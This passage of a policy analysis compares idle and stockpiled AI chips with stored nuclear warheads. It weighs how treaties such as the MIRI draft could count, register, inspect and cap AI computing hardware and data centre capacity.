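Under the first condition, chips can count as connected without a cable between them. Twenty H100s in boxes in a storeroom are a covered cluster, just like 20 running in a rack. The draft's examples include three servers of eight H100s each in one building, but it is unclear whether two buildings on the same site count as one place. The second condition has a threshold above the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so that ordinary users do not break the rule by accident.

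An owner can have at most 16 H100s without monitoring, which is two servers of eight. Two such servers cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that the two servers would take 7.3 days to do 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for requiring approval, and two years to do 10²⁴, its threshold for a ban.

An owner might try to avoid the rule by keeping 160 chips in ten buildings, 16 in each. If all ten groups worked together perfectly, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days. The draft forbids this, because chips that share a job form one cluster however slow the connection is. It also forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rule or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. But inspectors would have to find ten small sites, none of which looks unusual from outside.

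The draft is weaker if the chips in those ten buildings are idle. If the owner bought them separately and never connected them, they seem legal, because the draft allows unmonitored stockpiles of up to 16 H100-equivalents. The owner would break the rule only by bringing them together or linking them.

### The MIRI draft in detail

The draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run the inspections. It sets these limits on training:

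| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

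Within 120 days, each country would have to move every covered cluster to a declared site or declare the site where it already is. It would also have to give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Private companies could keep their chips and continue to run existing AI models on them.

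The 120-day deadline is hard to reconcile with the draft's own plan for finding chips. Under the schedule in an appendix, authorities would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 is expected to take two years.

Several provisions cover chips that are not running. If inspectors cannot be sure what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors or approved devices must continually confirm that it is off. Its chips remain on the register. Broken, defective and surplus chips also count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. START I similarly counted silos as full until their owner eliminated them.

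The coalition would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared cluster. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. These rules are meant to prevent a country from building up an undeclared store of new chips.

However, the draft does not cap the number of chips that a country may own. A country could declare a million H100s, switch them all off and still comply. Article VI comes closest to a cap by letting the United States and China jointly limit annual chip production. Its stated purpose is to prevent stockpiling that would shorten the time a country needs to build superintelligence after leaving the agreement. Article VI gives no number, and either country could block a limit because the decision requires consensus.

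Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They chose monitoring instead because chips have beneficial uses and because they think inspectors can track them. The draft therefore leaves in place the hardware a country would need for a violation, and relies on detecting the violation early and stopping it.

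The draft also has rules for a country that leaves. The nuclear treaties had no such rules for stored warheads. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either put its covered clusters under the coalition's control or make them permanently unusable. A government that leaves in order to build a banned system would have reason to refuse. If it did refuse, the draft would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement today.

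### Registers and location checks

A register can cover every chip without limiting how many there are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which chip owners or data centre operators report their chips and where they are to a central regulator. Because the duty to report comes from owning the chips, it would also apply to chips in a warehouse. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft also requires owners to concentrate chips in monitored sites.

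New chips are the easiest to register because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A regulator could record each chip as it leaves the factory, much as START I required a serial number for each mobile missile when it left the plant.

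Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the task harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

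Chips could also report their location, if their makers added this function to the firmware, the software built into the chip. Scher and colleagues treat this as a supplement, because owners could refuse the update and a government could probably defeat the security of current chips. It is even less useful for idle chips, which cannot respond without power. If a registered chip stops responding, it may be switched off, broken or in a secret data centre, and someone has to visit to find out.

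Satellites have a similar limitation. They can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100s, which uses around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Boxed chips need no power or cooling, so a warehouse full of them could look like any other warehouse.

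### How inspectors would treat unused chips

The idea of sampling an owner's chips goes back at least to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He wanted to verify rules on large training runs without inspecting every chip or revealing companies' secrets. His method has four steps:

1. An international body keeps a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip.
2. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model in its memory and keeps a digital fingerprint of it.
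3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the owner's list, then check their serial numbers, records and signs of tampering.
4. The owner provides a record of the training that produced each snapshot, and inspectors test whether it is genuine.

Shavit's directory would list chips in storage, and inspectors could ask to see them. But his method checks what chips have been used for in recent months, so an idle chip would pass. The directory includes idle chips mainly to stop an owner from training on chips the inspectors don't know about.

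Idle chips also make the sampling less efficient. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 for a banned run, and each of the 1,000 has recorded a snapshot. Inspectors who examine 230 chips have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If the owner has another 100,000 listed chips in storage, inspectors need about 460 checks for the same chance. They could avoid the extra work by sealing the stored chips and checking the seals. As with warheads, though, sampling the list would not reveal chips that are missing from it.

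Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in a world with 10 million AI chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, according to Epoch AI's count. He left some problems unsolved, including how to prove that a training record is genuine and what to do about older chips that lack the necessary security features.

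In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes the treaties between Washington and Moscow as limits on "ready-to-use" weapons. This is broadly right, although the INF Treaty and START I also covered some stored missiles. He found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. That judgment seems generous to the INF Treaty's system, which missed the undeclared SS-23s.

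Baker's example of a weaker system, the IAEA's earlier inspections, is more relevant to idle chips. Those inspections concentrated on nuclear facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. An AI agreement that inspected only declared data centres would have the same weakness. Baker still advises governments to start with an incomplete system, provided it has the legal powers to close the gaps later.

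Later work extends sampling to a chip's whole life. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, which would include any time in storage. The aim is to show that nobody has assembled large numbers of them into an undeclared cluster. It acknowledges that existing chips would be a challenge and suggests that inspectors could perhaps verify many of them retroactively. It also proposes sensors that measure power use from outside the chip. A sensor attached to a chip declared idle could reveal that the chip was running.

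Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 comparison concludes that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower. They think inspectors could control declared sites, by cutting the power as a last resort. But they cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is concealing them. The 10,000 figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the coalition reliably tracked new chips, it would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

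### The proposals compared

| Proposal or law | Unit counted | Treatment of idle chips | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations in training a model | Not counted | Developer notifies the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Operations in training a model | Not counted | Developer's own disclosures |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | Operations in training; processing speed | Depends on whether speed means capacity or actual use | Register of chip locations; reports on use |
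| Shavit | Operations in training | On the list and open to inspection, but not limited | Random inspections of chips and their records |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chip register | Chips owned | Registered | Reports to a central regulator |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tracking of chips | Chips, from manufacture to destruction | Included in random checks | Checks of location and owner |
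| MIRI draft | Operations in training; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; new chips | Same as running chips if more than 16 are together; smaller stores may stay unmonitored | Register, on-site inspectors, cameras, factory monitoring |

Public calls to slow AI development have been less specific. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Neither condition specifies a number of chips or operations. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps gives inspectors a unit to count.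 To turn them into a limit, governments would still have to decide whether it applied to training runs, clusters or every chip.

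## Idle AI chips compared with stored warheads

If governments limited only running clusters, chips in storage would go uncounted, as stored warheads did. How much this matters depends on how many chips are idle, how quickly an owner could start them, and how much computing they would add.

### How many chips are idle

Many AI chips are already idle, mainly because their owners lack the electricity to run them. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, uses the term "dark GPUs" for chips that a company has bought but can't switch on or fully use.

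TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying on a podcast in November 2025 that his problem was not the supply of chips but that "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A shell is a data centre building that has power and other infrastructure but no computers yet. In the fuller quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he says only that Microsoft "may actually have" a stock of chips it can't plug in, and he gives no number.

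In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal emails from August in which Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks that month and about $3 billion a month afterwards. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), some of Amazon's data centres had floor space for the racks but no power, so the equipment went to warehouses. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that the report doesn't show that all of these racks were idle. Amazon called it good practice to keep finished hardware near the sites that will use it.

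Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling). At that price, $5 billion buys roughly 90,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which have the computing capacity of more than 200,000 H100s.

The largest estimate comes from Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, who thinks $200 billion to $300 billion of chips, or about 8 to 12 GW by the same conversion, could be in storage or without power. One of his supporting figures looks too low. In Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, he estimates that data centres with only 3 GW of IT load opened in 2025. But OpenAI's own figures imply that it alone added about 1.3 GW that year, and it uses only about an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity.

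A large idle stock doesn't require hoarding, however. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with a median of about one quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. At that rate of growth, a one-quarter delay means that about 24% of all computing capacity ever sold is not yet running. The share is 13% for a delay of half a quarter and 42% for two quarters. On a world stock of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, that range is about two to six million.

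The delay in this calculation is assumed, not measured. Epoch AI also uses an assumed delay to work out which chips are in a data centre, so its figures for installed chips can't reveal a deliberate reserve. Subtracting installed capacity from sales can't reveal one either. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power, including cooling. Its database of 96 large data centres has 19.6 GW on the same basis, but that figure is from late 2026 and covers only about 45% of deployed capacity (uncertainty range 30% to 78%).

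The number of idle chips in China is also uncertain, but China's share of the world total limits it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Even if half of China's capacity were unused, the idle half would be about 5% of the world total. The estimate relies on customs records, which could miss smuggled chips.

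Sales figures also leave out components. According to Epoch AI, companies usually sell a finished chip weeks or months after making its main parts. A country could therefore hold memory and unpackaged processors that don't appear in any chip count.

### What it takes to start a stored chip

An AI chip needs a server with ordinary processors and memory, fast connections to other chips, power and cooling. A full rack of GB300s holds 72 AI chips, draws up to 142 kilowatts and uses liquid cooling. Engineers have to connect and test all this before the rack can reliably join a training run.

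Installing chips is usually faster than building the data center that houses them. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large sites take between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. In western Texas, an Amazon manager told his team that the company would have to build housing for construction workers, because electricians and plumbers were scarce and projects would last two or three years.

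Transformers can take even longer. Before 2020, American buyers waited 24 to 30 months for a large one, and the wait can now reach five years, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China* (2026). Companies can order transformers before they start building, so these times overlap.

Analysts disagree about how many data center projects are late. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the American sites due that year would be delayed or cancelled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros 2026) rejects the version of this claim that spread in the press. The number of idle chips can't be worked out from either side's figures, because a company can send chips meant for a late site to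 another one.

The delay for a particular chip depends on where it is:

| Condition of the chips | What is missing | Likely time before training starts |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed, with no powered site | Building, power, cooling, installation | One to four years, or longer if transformers are late |
| Boxed, with a powered site standing empty | Installation, networking, testing | Six weeks to six months |
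| Installed at a site without enough power | Grid connection or generators | Months to years |
| Installed at a powered site but switched off | Only the decision to start | Hours or days |
| Running permitted work | Only a change of software | Hours or days |

The first two times follow from the construction and installation figures above. The others are rougher judgments, and the last applies only if the chips already have connections fast enough for training. Many chips used to answer users' questions are spread over several sites and might not have such connections.

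Chips doing permitted work are probably the largest group that an owner could quickly switch to training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic used more than a million. Most of the world's AI computing capacity was outside these two companies. A rule that counts only training clusters would omit nearly all the chips doing other work, even though they are running.

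### A reserve of 100,000 chips

Suppose a cap lets a country run 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 6.2 × 10²⁶ in 180 days.

The country also has 100,000 identical chips in storage. If it breaks out on the first day and needs 60 days to start them, they run for 120 days and add about 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations, or two thirds more. A different delay changes the result as follows:

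| Days before stored chips start | Operations they add in 180 days | Increase | Day on which the total reaches 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 90 |
| 30 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 83% | 105 |
| 60 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 67% | 120 |
| 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 50% | 135 |
| 120 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 33% | 150 |
| 180 | 0 | 0% | 180 |

The last column may be the most useful for a treaty. The reserve lets the country finish the same run 60 days early if the delay is 60 days, but only 30 days early if the delay is 120 days.

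A larger reserve can make up for a slow start. If the country had 300,000 stored chips and needed 120 days to start them, it would still double its total over 180 days. These figures assume the new chips join the run smoothly, but engineers might have to reorganise the run, and a larger cluster might achieve less than 40%.

The stored chips matter only if the training run lasts longer than the delay in starting them. The 100,000 legal chips would pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 29 days, long before the stored chips started. They would pass 10²⁴ operations, above which the MIRI draft bans training, in about seven hours. For a limit that low, the main danger is misuse of the legal cluster, and a cap on chips would need to be far below 100,000.

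The reserve matters for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of that size would take the legal cluster 145 days, or 102 with the reserve.

Early detection would greatly reduce the reserve's value. If the other side stopped the run on day 90, the stored chips would have worked for only 30 days and added a third to the total. If it stopped the run within 60 days, they would have added nothing.

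### Data centre capacity as the launcher

A stored warhead needs an empty place on a missile before it can be used, just as a stored chip needs a place with power and cooling. Powered data centre capacity is therefore the closest counterpart to the launcher. Data centres, like silos, are also slow to build and visible from above.

Satellite images of a data center show its cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the site can support. It thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In September 2024 the largest site, Colossus 1, had the capacity of 100,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures for servers and other equipment, that many H100s need about 145 megawatts of IT power.

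Smaller and less typical sites are harder to monitor by satellite. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips. Many sites below 100 megawatts are also missing from Epoch AI's database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. Governments would need to agree on such instructions before using them to judge compliance.

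A limit on data centres modelled on New START's ceiling of 800 would cover all powered capacity, used or empty. Inspectors would not need to know whether a building was full of chips, because it would count the same either way.

Such a limit matters most if a treaty makes countries reduce the number of chips they run. Suppose a country has 200,000 H100s split equally between two data centres, and the treaty allows it to run 100,000. The cheapest way to comply is to switch off one site and leave everything in place. The country could then restart those 100,000 chips within hours or days, so its reserve would be close to the no-delay case in the first row of the table. Electricity shortages wouldn't prevent this, because the closed site would still have its grid connection.

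A capacity limit would make the country dismantle part of the closed site. Under New START's ratio of 800 to 700, it could keep 166 megawatts of capacity while running 145 megawatts of chips, which would leave room for about 14,300 stored chips. If the country started those chips after 60 days, they would add about 10% to the operations performed in 180 days, compared with 67% from the full reserve. To use the other 85,700 stored chips, it would have to restore the old site or build a new one.

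A site would probably have to lose its cooling units and transformers to count as eliminated. Satellites could detect their removal, and replacement transformers can take years to arrive. But an owner that kept the old transformers could reinstall them much sooner, so the treaty would have to cover stored transformers too.

A power limit would let a data centre owner replace old chips with more efficient ones, just as New START's ceiling left room for uploading warheads. Epoch AI's figures imply that 145 megawatts can run about 70,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which have the computing capacity of 176,000 H100s. That is 76% more than H100s could provide with the same power. The swap would take installation work and some downtime, but the building would look much the same from above.

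The limit would therefore also need a record of the chips inside each data centre. Banks and hospitals use data centres that governments would not want to cap, so the limit would have to define AI data centres in a way that excludes those, a problem negotiators never had with missile silos.

### Differences between chips and warheads

| | Stored warhead | Stored AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Time to activate | Days or weeks on bombers, months on submarines, years on ICBMs | Hours to months at a powered site, often years without one |
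| Visibility | Kept in a bunker, usually at a recognisable military site | Could be in any warehouse |
| Ageing | Tritium needs regular replacement, but the weapon can last for decades | Newer chips quickly overtake it |
| New production | Very slow in the United States | Growing rapidly |
| Ordinary use | None | Search, advertising, science and many others |
| Gain from breakout | More warheads ready for use at once | Operations that accumulate over months |

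A fixed reserve of chips quickly becomes less important while companies keep building. The 100,000 H100-equivalents that made Colossus 1 the world's largest AI data centre in 2024 are 9% of the 1.1 million at its successor, Colossus 2. A treaty that stopped production would end that decline, and the same stored chips could train better models every year if training methods kept improving.

An old reserve is less necessary when production continues. Amazon's expected deliveries, at $3 billion a month, amount to more than 50,000 chips a month, so one company could buy another 100,000 in about two months. The United States makes plutonium pits so slowly that it can quickly add many deployed warheads only by drawing on its reserve. A government that wants more chips can usually buy them, if its treaty allows production and it can find the power to run them.

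Chips also have many private owners, but five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. A treaty would have to specify whether the owner or the user must report the chips. Otherwise, a company could stay under its limit by renting from several owners.

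Private ownership makes deliberate reserves somewhat less likely, because idle chips earn nothing. The servers and networking for 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's rate. A company has little reason to keep that much hardware in a warehouse for years, but a government might. The more likely reserve is a surplus that a company bought before the cap and doesn't want to scrap. It would pose the same threat to the other side as a planned reserve.

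The gains from breakout also differ. A warhead adds to a country's force as soon as it is on a missile, and a later agreement can require its removal. A chip adds little on its first day, which gives the other side time to respond. But once training is finished, the owner can copy the model onto ordinary storage drives and keep it after inspectors have sealed every chip, and the inspectors could not confirm that the owner had deleted every copy. Late detection is therefore worse in one respect for a chip breakout than for an upload, because neither side can return to its earlier position.

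### Whether to count every chip

Counting every chip would close the loophole for stored chips but impose a heavy burden. Inspectors would have to visit warehouses and small server rooms, and owners would have to reveal where valuable equipment is and perhaps which customers use it. Much of the burden would fall on businesses that never train large models.

Public data would be a poor starting point for such a count. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems, but only an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) sorts Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced, with no separate category for chips in storage.

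Counting only active clusters is much cheaper, leaves most ordinary users alone, and lets outsiders check the largest clusters by satellite. But it gives an owner that reaches the limit a reason to store surplus chips instead of destroying them. If chip production continued at the pace of 2025, when the world's stock tripled, the chips made after a freeze on running clusters would equal the running stock in about eight months. That pace is an upper limit, because companies would buy far fewer chips if they couldn't run them, though a government preparing for the end of the treaty might buy them anyway.

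A cap on powered capacity would reduce the danger without requiring inspectors to search every warehouse, especially if factories also reported each new chip. It would work best against large reserves. A country could still install a few thousand stored chips at a small site that satellites miss, but they would add only a few per cent to the 100,000 in the example.

Under either way of counting, an owner could switch chips from permitted work to a banned training run within hours or days. Stored warheads have no equivalent of this permitted work. A complete register would show how many chips there are, and a capacity limit would restrict where they could run, but only checks on what they are computing would address this risk.
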